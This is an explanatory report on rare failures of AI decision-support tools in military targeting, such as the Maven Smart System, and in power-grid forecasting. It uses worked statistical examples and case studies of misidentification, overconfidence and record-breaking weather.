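# Rare failures of AI in military decision support and critical infrastructure

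## What these systems do and what a long-tail failure is

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets and to plan operations. Operators of critical infrastructure (systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as power, water and transport) use it to forecast demand, spot faults and advise control-room staff. Most of this software is decision support. It gathers information, makes predictions or recommends actions, but a person formally makes the decision. Such software can perform well on everyday cases and still fail in a very rare situation, where a single mistake may kill people or black out a city. A long-tail failure is an error in one of the many situations that are each rare but together make up a significant share of use.

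The evidence about such failures varies in strength. Investigators have documented some in AI systems. Others occurred in older automation that shares a mechanism with AI, and many exist so far only in simulations or in arguments about what could happen.

### Military uses

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) groups the military uses into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness covers mapping friendly and enemy forces and noticing odd ship movements. Planning covers choosing artillery targets, pairing them with weapons, arranging resupply and drafting courses of action. Prediction covers questions such as which engine will break down next and whether a plan will succeed. The paper leaves out physical control, such as steering a missile in its last seconds, because no person uses the output to make a decision.

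The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label drone imagery automatically. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public description. The platform combines intelligence from many sources on one map; the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan satellite and drone video for objects and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a target, compares the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Large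 language models, the technology behind chatbots, appear to let users ask questions in plain language and search for patterns across thousands of detections.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case. The software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target starts to move, the analyst asks for options that use forces already in position, and the software suggests a munition with a larger blast and gives a new estimate of harm. A commander and a military lawyer weigh that trade-off, but the software has chosen the options and computed the figures they use. An early mistake about what a building is would carry through every later step.

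Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In October, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level of its covered commands, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has also examined how similar tools could be used beyond targeting, to manage ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties.

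Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). It is harder to tell how much checking this formal arrangement allows. The officials whom Harper quotes gave numbers of users and of targets struck. These figures show how widely and how fast the system is used, but not how often anyone catches a mistake. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, according to CSIS, a US Army corps using Maven matched the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000, which leaves far fewer people to notice an odd entry.

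### Infrastructure uses

Infrastructure operators run AI alongside operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance on combining the two, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme that arranges an industrial operation in levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the offices at the top.

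| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models and reveal deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process automatically | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
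| 3: site-wide supervision | Monitoring and data archives for a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of combined plant and office data |

An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and keeping memory. Direct control belongs mainly at level 1, anomaly detection at levels 1 and 2, and advice to operators at level 3. Demand forecasting for an entire grid is not listed separately, but its output goes to control-room staff, so level 3 is the nearest fit. Systems up to level 3 mostly use predictive models, while language models are typically used in the business layers above.

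The Texas grid operator ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, is an example of how far adoption has gone. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in service, one for battery charge and one for the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each averages the results of seven models, and ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather conditions, which suggests that its engineers do not expect one method to work in all conditions. A tool to detect market price anomalies was still in development in August 2025. ERCOT described language models that advise operators and control policies learned by trial and error only as possibilities.

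Tools that advise operators have since moved into trials. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes work by a US national laboratory and Amazon Web Services to evaluate such tools in a test control centre. Utilities typically use AI to prioritise maintenance and forecast demand. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back wider deployment. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit direct control by AI where no human is in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

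### How rare cases add up

A few common kinds of situation account for most of a system's use. The long tail is the many other kinds that each occur very rarely. An edge case is one of these rare situations, and it is often an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, such as a cold evening, a power line out for repair and a wind farm producing less than expected. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent allow more than a million combinations. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* quotes Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who puts the number of plausible scenarios for the American grid in the billions and says operators analyse a handful of them. He was presenting AI models as a way to examine more scenarios, but the number matters just as much to anyone who has to vouch for such a model.

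Take 1,000 kinds of situation, no two of which can occur at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per decision. Together they make up

1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100,

or 1% of use. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will meet about 100 of these cases daily, yet any particular kind will come round only once in ten days on average. Operators may therefore meet rare cases all the time and have almost no experience of any one of them.

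The same difficulty arises in training. If the model's developers collect 100,000 examples at random, they can expect an average of one example of each rare kind. The probability that a given kind never appears is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so about 370 of the 1,000 rare kinds will be missing. Testers face a similar shortage, since it takes roughly 300,000 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that an error is rarer than 1 in 100,000.

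### Why average accuracy misleads

Average accuracy counts every mistake as equal. Risk, in the definition that CISA takes from the US standards institute NIST, combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives an expected cost per decision. Consider a system with two faults:

| Fault | Frequency | Cost of each error | Expected cost per decision |
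|---|---|---|---|
| Common and cheap | 1 in 100 | 1 unit | 0.01 |
| Rare and severe | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 units | 0.1 |

Developers who use accuracy to decide which fault to fix will choose the common one, even though the rare one does ten times as much harm overall. The rare fault occurs a thousandth as often, but each error does 10,000 times as much harm. The system starts with an accuracy of 98.999% and an expected harm of 0.11. Removing the common fault raises accuracy to 99.999% but reduces expected harm only to 0.10. If developers remove the rare fault instead, expected harm falls to 0.01, while accuracy barely changes, to 99.000%.

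Expected cost also has weaknesses. It requires a common scale for outcomes as different as a wasted maintenance visit and a death. Both numbers in the rare row are usually guesses, and an error in either changes the result. An average over many decisions is also of little use to an organisation that could not survive the worst one. These are reasons to use expected cost carefully, but they don't make accuracy an adequate measure.

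### When conditions change

A rare case can become common through distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. In 2020, as Probasco and colleagues recall, models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. Moving a model to a new place can also cause a shift. In their example, a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. In industrial plants the shift may be gradual, as when engineers alter a production process and the model's accuracy slowly declines.

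An operating envelope, the stated conditions under which a system is approved for use, is meant to contain this problem. The envelope is easier to write when the task is narrow. A tool that computes which ground an observer can see from a given point, for example, has a clear one. Probasco and colleagues contrast this tool with early demonstrations of language-model assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone, all through one chat window. CSET's guidance recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such tools. These limits help only if somebody notices when the system is operating outside them, and the person at the screen cannot always see a drop in performance.

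### Three sources of failure

In an **unfamiliar-input failure**, the model receives something unlike its training data and gives a poor answer, sometimes with high confidence. The flood model in a German town failed this way. A demand forecast could do the same during a freeze like the one in Texas in February 2021, when the winter peak reached 69 gigawatts, against an "extreme" case of 67, according to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025).

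In a **wrong-record failure**, the input looks ordinary and the model may work as its designers intended, but a stored fact is false or out of date. ERCOT traced most anomalies in its market prices to erroneous input data for the program that schedules power plants, and some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. That program is conventional software, so the case shows how this failure happens in older automation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can enter decisions to use force in the same way, and an outdated target record is at issue in the strike on a school in Minab during the war with Iran.

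A correct output can contribute to a failure when it is used in the wrong setting. A forecast of the most likely demand can be sound, but a planner who treats it as the worst case will hold too little in reserve. A detector may correctly mark a lorry, and a hurried reader may assume the lorry is military. Such mistakes become more likely as a system spreads to new uses. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes Maven's spread from intelligence into logistics, force readiness and budgeting, where a label or score made for one purpose may reach people who need it for another.

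These failures need different remedies. Varied training data help with unfamiliar inputs but not with a false database entry. A monitor that flags strange inputs will also miss the false entry, because the entry looks normal. Misuse of a correct output may not affect the model's measured performance, so someone has to review the decision to find the misuse.

### What the two domains share, and where they part

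Military decision support and critical infrastructure both have few real disasters to learn from. CSET points out that data about combat are scarce, and CISA and its partners list "the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases" among the data problems of industrial sites. When the staff of a power grid prevent accidents, models also have fewer examples to train on. The stakes are high in both domains, and both rely on human operators to catch the software's errors.

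In war, unlike in weather forecasting, an opponent can adapt to the system. An enemy who discovers that a detector misses vehicles under a certain kind of netting will put that netting on all of them, and a 1-in-100,000 case becomes the usual one. Deception also corrupts the data. Because electricity obeys known laws, engineers can calculate how a power network would respond to a fault that has never happened, but commanders have no comparable method for a battle. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found adequate validation for few of the tactical and operational models that go beyond physics.

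Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from military failures. Even the CSIS account of Maven relies partly on unpublished company documents. Infrastructure runs continuously, so operators can compare a demand forecast with actual demand within hours, and they build up a long record of ordinary errors. But because the systems must keep running, operators have little chance to take one out of service and test it under dangerous conditions.

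The contrast between military and infrastructure tools has exceptions. A missile's path also follows physical laws, hackers attack power grids, and electricity demand depends on what millions of people decide to do. It is more useful to ask whether known physical laws govern what a tool predicts and whether anyone gains by making it fail than to ask whether an army or a utility owns it.

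## Misidentifying objects in unfamiliar scenes

Software that labels vehicles and people in drone or satellite images usually relies on an image classifier. This model takes in pixels and returns a probability for each label its developers have defined, such as "tank", "lorry" or "no vehicle". Its mistakes on unfamiliar scenes come largely from how developers train it.

### How training neglects rare scenes

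Developers start with hand-labelled images. A single algorithm for Project Maven might need 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. For each image, the model assigns probabilities to the labels, and a formula called the loss converts these into a penalty. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and about 1.2 when p is 0.30. The training program averages the penalty over a batch of images and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower that average. It repeats this for many thousands of batches.

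Suppose 200 of the 10,000 training images show snow. At first, the model is about equally bad at everything, so snow accounts for only about 2% of the average loss and the model mostly learns from the other images. As its errors on those images shrink, snow makes up a larger share of the loss. But a large model can then reduce the loss by memorising the 200 snow images, which does little to help it identify objects in new snow scenes. Developers can count each snow image ten times to raise its weight, but they can do this only for conditions they thought to label. Repeating an image of a tank also doesn't show the model the tank's other sides.

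The loss function does not favour the features that a person would use. If nearly every tank in the training images stands on pale sand with a dark shadow beside it and tracks behind it, the shadow and tracks predict the label about as well as the turret and gun do. The model may come to rely on them, which researchers call shortcut learning. Test images from the same desert will not reveal the problem, because the shadow and tracks predict the label there too.

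Average accuracy hides the damage. Take a model that is right on 95% of ordinary images, which make up 98% of the test, and on 30% of images taken in snow, which make up the other 2%:

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.931 + 0.006 = 0.937

The model scores 93.7% overall, even though it fails in most scenes with snow. That is only 1.3 points below the 95% it would score if it handled snow as well as everything else. In winter, when 60% of the scenes contain snow, the same model's accuracy falls to 56%.

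### Why confidence stays high

An operator might hope that the model would at least report low confidence in such scenes. But a classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that must add up to 1. With two labels, the probability of "tank" is

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a is the raw score for "tank" and b the raw score for "no tank". If a exceeds b by 2.2, the model reports 90% confidence, and if the gap is 4.4, it reports almost 99%. Only the gap matters. The formula has no term for how closely the image resembles the training images. If a long dark shadow adds to the tank score, a longer one may add more, even when a snowdrift casts it.

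Training also tends to push the scores apart. The penalty keeps falling as p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so the program keeps widening the gap even after the model labels every training image correctly. Developers can correct for this by calibration, adjusting the scores until about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. But they calibrate on sample images, and the correction may not hold for other kinds of images. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) illustrates the danger with an invented case in which a model labels a Soviet-era T-72 tank hostile with 89% confidence because it looks like the enemy vehicles in the training data, although allied troops are driving it.

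In 2021 US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles, using data from a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above. On the second task it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

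Later accounts of this result are imprecise. The 90% was the program's confidence, not its measured accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the angle. Military Times has since described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That explains the poor accuracy better than the confidence. More varied images would have helped with this view, but the scoring formula would have remained just as insensitive to the next unfamiliar one. Varied images are also hard to get. Defense One points out that driverless car developers can photograph pedestrians from every side, but armed forces have far fewer chances to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles. Many researchers therefore add artificial images derived from real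 ones.

### Maven's results in the field

Maven's early models made similar mistakes in operations. According to *Point, click, destroy*, they labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan the next year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports, citing Manson's book, that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

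Some of the models also did worse in a new setting, succeeding 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A model that had learned to pick out people by their contrast with the ground would fail in this way. But jungle also hides people, so a human analyst might have done worse there too.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models had trouble with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says American staff responded by gathering more satellite images and having the models retrained overnight on pictures of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The military kept about two dozen of the more than 1,500 algorithms it had in 2021–22 for use in Ukraine. Kraus reports that the US Army's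 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians on its busiest day.

Yet long after Maven went into use there, it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, an area of ten kilometres by ten would contain 1,000 false detections. The share of real tanks that a model finds does not reflect these errors.

According to the most widely repeated measurement, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times repeated these figures in an article about the Minab school strike and added that accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints the opening of a Bloomberg report from 29 February 2024, which describes a 2020 exercise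 in which soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the software's choice of target, a decommissioned tank.

According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the figures came from tests, the human analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, and the training images were mainly of deserts. Neither this summary nor Military Times states how many images the tests used, how long the analysts had to look at them or how many showed bad weather. If a fifth of the images showed bad weather and the model got 30% of those right, it would need to score 67.5% on the rest to average 60%. If half of them did, it would need to score 90% on the rest. The same average could therefore describe very different tools, so it is a mistake to treat 60% as a fixed property of Maven, even apart from the figure's age.

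Newer measurements are scarce. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but CSIS publishes no error rates, and a faster platform does not necessarily have more accurate detectors. Outsiders have few ways to check because, as Kraus notes, the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

In summer 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Maven models adapted for drones could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers. But Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on these drones had not been successful. She attributed this partly to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone, so the outcome alone is weak evidence about the models' accuracy.

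### The strike at Barisha and civilian deaths in Somalia

The news site The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, jointly investigated Maven's early use. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

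These facts do not show that Maven misidentified anything, since there really was a vehicle. The fatal error was treating it as a threat, and how much the software contributed to that error depends on what label it attached and what else the commander knew. The case fits the misuse of a correct output at least as well as a failure of recognition.

The investigation also looked at Somalia. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version that Airwars published, uses Manson's date of December 2017 for Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase and compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after it. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a second-hand summary of the investigation. Deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

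| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 or so reflect more deaths per strike. Roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the 153 later ones. With numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

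Airwars compiles its record from official military statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media and military documents that journalists obtained, as The Intercept (2020) explained. It also grades the reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions have killed at least 91 civilians since 2007, counting only incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation. US forces have confirmed five deaths. The investigation's minimum for four years alone is 104, which suggests that the investigation used a wider set of reports or relied on revised records.

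Several policy changes coincided with Maven's arrival. Shortly beforehand, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and deaths without AI. Poor intelligence on the ground could have done so too. A senior Somali security official quoted in The Nation's *Death From Above* thought there was too little ground intelligence to justify any strikes.

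The starting date, December 2017, is another weakness because it marks when Maven arrived, which may be well before it influenced any strike. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept itself accepts that establishing AI's role in a large sample is nearly impossible. The figures cannot show that Maven caused the additional deaths but, as Shabibi concludes, they also do not support the claim that it made strikes safer.

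### Camouflage and decoys

An opponent can make a rare input common without understanding the model, by noticing which vehicles survive and covering others the same way. Suppose a model finds 95% of uncovered vehicles and 30% of those under a certain kind of netting. When only 2% of vehicles have the netting, the model finds 93.7% of all vehicles. Once the opponent puts netting on 80% of its vehicles, the model finds 43%.

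Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate, not a test result, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and has little reason to understate what they can do. He expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, where armies do not camouflage their vehicles.

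Decoys can make a model mistake fake targets for real ones. A decoy has to reproduce only the features that the model relies on, which may be much cheaper than fooling a person standing next to it. If a scene contains 100 real vehicles and 300 decoys, and the model marks 95 of the vehicles and 240 of the decoys as real, only 28% of its marks are correct. A test that used only real vehicles would still give it a score of 95%. Each false mark wastes an analyst's time or, if nobody catches it, a munition.

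Additional sensors make deception harder. Maven also uses radar and infrared data, and netting that hides a tank from a camera may not hide its heat. But opponents can add heaters or radar reflectors to their decoys. Retraining is the other remedy. In Ukraine it took only a night, but the Americans had a long column of tanks to photograph. Well-hidden vehicles yield few pictures, and the opponent may have changed the disguise before anyone has labelled the pictures.

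### Whether the models do better than tired analysts

Supporters of Maven reply that people miss things too. Manson describes teams of five who stared at a screen all day when the project began and still missed a lot. During one live raid, according to Kraus, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Another time, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but when the military later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

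These stories are weak evidence about typical performance. The testers who replayed the shepherd video knew it contained a man, and *Point, click, destroy* does not report how many false detections Maven makes in similar footage. In the only direct numerical comparison, the analysts did better than Maven, at 84% against 60%.

However, that comparison leaves out the imagery that analysts never look at. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. If analysts can watch a tenth of the footage and find 84% of the objects in it, they find 8.4% of the total. A model that finds 60% of the objects in all the footage does far better. Analysts would have to watch about 71% of the footage to match it, or somewhat less if they knew where to look.

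This is a good argument for using such models to search, but it doesn't apply to decisions to fire, where a false detection may get someone killed and someone has to judge what a person or vehicle is doing. One member of the Maven team claimed that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Kraus finds the broader effect of automation on civilian deaths unclear. Maven picked out the shepherd much faster than the analyst had, and a detection like that can stop a strike. But at Barisha it picked out a car that the observers had missed, and the commander attacked it.

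## Forecasting weather and electricity demand beyond the historical record

Grid operators use forecasts to decide today which power stations will run tomorrow. AI forecasting models, like image classifiers, learn from past examples, but record-breaking weather has never happened before at that place and time of year. A forecast is a number rather than a label, so its typical error differs from a classifier's. The model may correctly predict a very hot day but put the temperature several degrees too low.

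### From the weather forecast to the reserve

A weather model predicts temperature, wind and sunlight at points across a map. A demand model combines the predicted temperature with the hour and the day of the week to estimate how much electricity people will use. Other models estimate what wind and solar farms will produce. Operators subtract that output from demand to find how much the remaining power stations must supply. They schedule those stations, plus a reserve to cover forecast errors and breakdowns.

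Some power stations take so long to start that a better forecast the evening before they are needed comes too late. Three days before the worst of a severe freeze in February 2021, SPP, the grid operator for part of the central United States, began ordering such stations to run, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid.

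An error in the weather forecast carries through to every later step. Suppose each extra degree of heat adds 1 gigawatt (GW) of demand and operators hold 3 GW in reserve. If the forecast is 2°C too low, the reserve covers the difference. If it is 7°C too low, operators are 4 GW short, even with a perfect demand model. The demand model may add its own error, because it has no examples of demand at that temperature either.

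Wind can cause more abrupt errors. Many turbines shut down to prevent damage when the wind reaches about 25 metres per second. If the forecast is 23 metres per second and the storm brings 28, operators expect full output from these turbines and get none.

### Why squared error leads to understated extremes

Many AI weather models give a single value for each place and time. Developers usually train them to minimise squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but this doesn't ensure that the models forecast extremes well, because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes given what is known when the forecast is made.

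Take a day with a 90% chance of 38°C and a 10% chance of 46°C, which would be a record. The expected squared error of a forecast x is

0.9(x − 38)² + 0.1(x − 46)²,

and it is lowest at x = 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 46 = 38.8. On the nine ordinary days in ten, this forecast is 0.8°C too high. On the record day it is 7.2°C too low. The model has made no mistake about the odds, yet it predicts a temperature that will not occur in either case. Training on absolute error instead gives the median, 38°C, which contains no sign of the hotter outcome.

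A probabilistic forecast gives separate chances for an ordinary day and for extreme heat. Forecasters usually produce one from an ensemble, a set of model runs that each represent a possible future. Suppose about five of 50 runs reached 46°C, which is 8°C hotter than an ordinary day. If demand rose by 1 GW per degree, operators would see a 10% chance of needing an extra 8 GW. They could then compare the cost of extra reserve with a tenth of the cost of a shortage.

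### The evidence for a structural limit

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that forecast single values, with HRES. HRES is the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and solves equations of atmospheric physics. The study defined a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that grid point and calendar month in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, with neighbouring points in the same heatwave counted separately.

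Across all days, the AI models mostly beat HRES. But on record-breaking days, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and understated their intensity. The models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models also tended to fail on the same events, so averaging several of them would give less protection than if their errors were independent.

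Zhang and colleagues inferred that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" near the extremes in their training data, a limit that physical equations don't have. His co-author Sebastian Engelke told the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. They propose remedies including adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI with physical models.

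### Why scoring only record days can mislead

Suppose the day with a 10% chance of 46°C were repeated 100 times, and the temperature reached 46°C on ten of them. One forecaster always predicts 38.8°C and another always predicts 46°C. Over all 100 days, the first is far more accurate, with a mean squared error of 5.8 against 57.6. On the ten record days alone, the first forecaster's error is 51.8 and the second's is zero. Scoring only the extreme days therefore favors a forecaster who predicts an extreme every day, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

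Selecting record days can also produce the growing error that Zhang and colleagues observed. If the hotter outcome is 48°C instead of 46°C, the mean rises only to 39.0°C and the shortfall on record days grows from 7.2°C to 9.0°C. The shortfall is always 90% of the gap between the two outcomes, even though the forecaster knows the odds exactly. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Beyond the record* and conclude that a growing shortfall alone is not evidence of a ceiling.

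However, the argument does not fully explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physical model. If it were a random draw from the same odds, it would predict 38°C nine times in ten, and its mean squared error on record days would be 57.6, worse than the 51.8 of the average forecast. To beat the average forecast on those days, a single run needs better information, a tendency to predict extremes, or an advantage from the data used for scoring.

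Zhang also co-authored a later study of this, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compared HRES with three AI models on the same cases from 2022 and against the same data. The counts below, calculated from the rates it reports, are per 1,000 heat records that occurred over land and pool forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
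|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and a score that covers only record days leaves out its 990 false alarms. But for cold and wind, it predicted roughly the right number of records and still had the smallest errors on record days. The data used for scoring come from the European Centre's own system, which may have helped HRES slightly. Even so, the AI models may have a real weakness.

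When Biegert and colleagues used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES scored worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. But that score is biased too, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A grid operator would usually want the opposite. HRES catches 263 more records than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms. If each miss and each false alarm had a fixed cost, HRES would be the better choice whenever a miss cost more than about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio could easily be higher than that, because an unnecessary reserve costs fuel and wages, while a missed heatwave can cause a blackout.

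Operators could also treat any Aurora forecast within a degree or two of the record as a warning. How well this works depends on how much information the forecasts contain, and studies have reached different conclusions about that. Zhang and colleagues varied the warning threshold and found that HRES still separated records from other cases better than GraphCast did. Biegert and colleagues found similar amounts of information in all the models, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reported that, after statistical correction, the AI models usually had more potential than the physical one to predict extremes. But as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, that correction was fitted to the same forecasts it was scored on, so operators could not count on the same gain in future.

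### Tests of probabilistic AI models

Two papers from October 2026 avoid comparing an average with a single run. They compare AI ensembles with the European Centre's physical ensemble.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared both with the raw physical ensemble and, because weather services rarely issue raw output, with a version that had a standard statistical correction for its average error and spread. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of observed heat records were hotter than every forecast in the raw physical ensemble. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–16% for the corrected ensemble.

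A forecaster relying on the raw physical ensemble would thus have had no warning of about two in five records. But these percentages, too, cover only record days, so a forecast can score well by predicting records too often. The corrected ensemble missed the fewest records, but three days ahead it predicted about 1.4 times as many as occurred. Its low miss rate also shows that conventional statistics, without AI, can widen an ensemble enough to include most records.

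The stronger evidence comes from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 for none. For an event that happens one day in ten, always forecasting 100% scores 0.90, always forecasting 0% scores 0.10, and always forecasting 10% scores 0.09, the best possible score with those odds. In forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physical ensemble's score for heat records by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the statistical correction by 14%.

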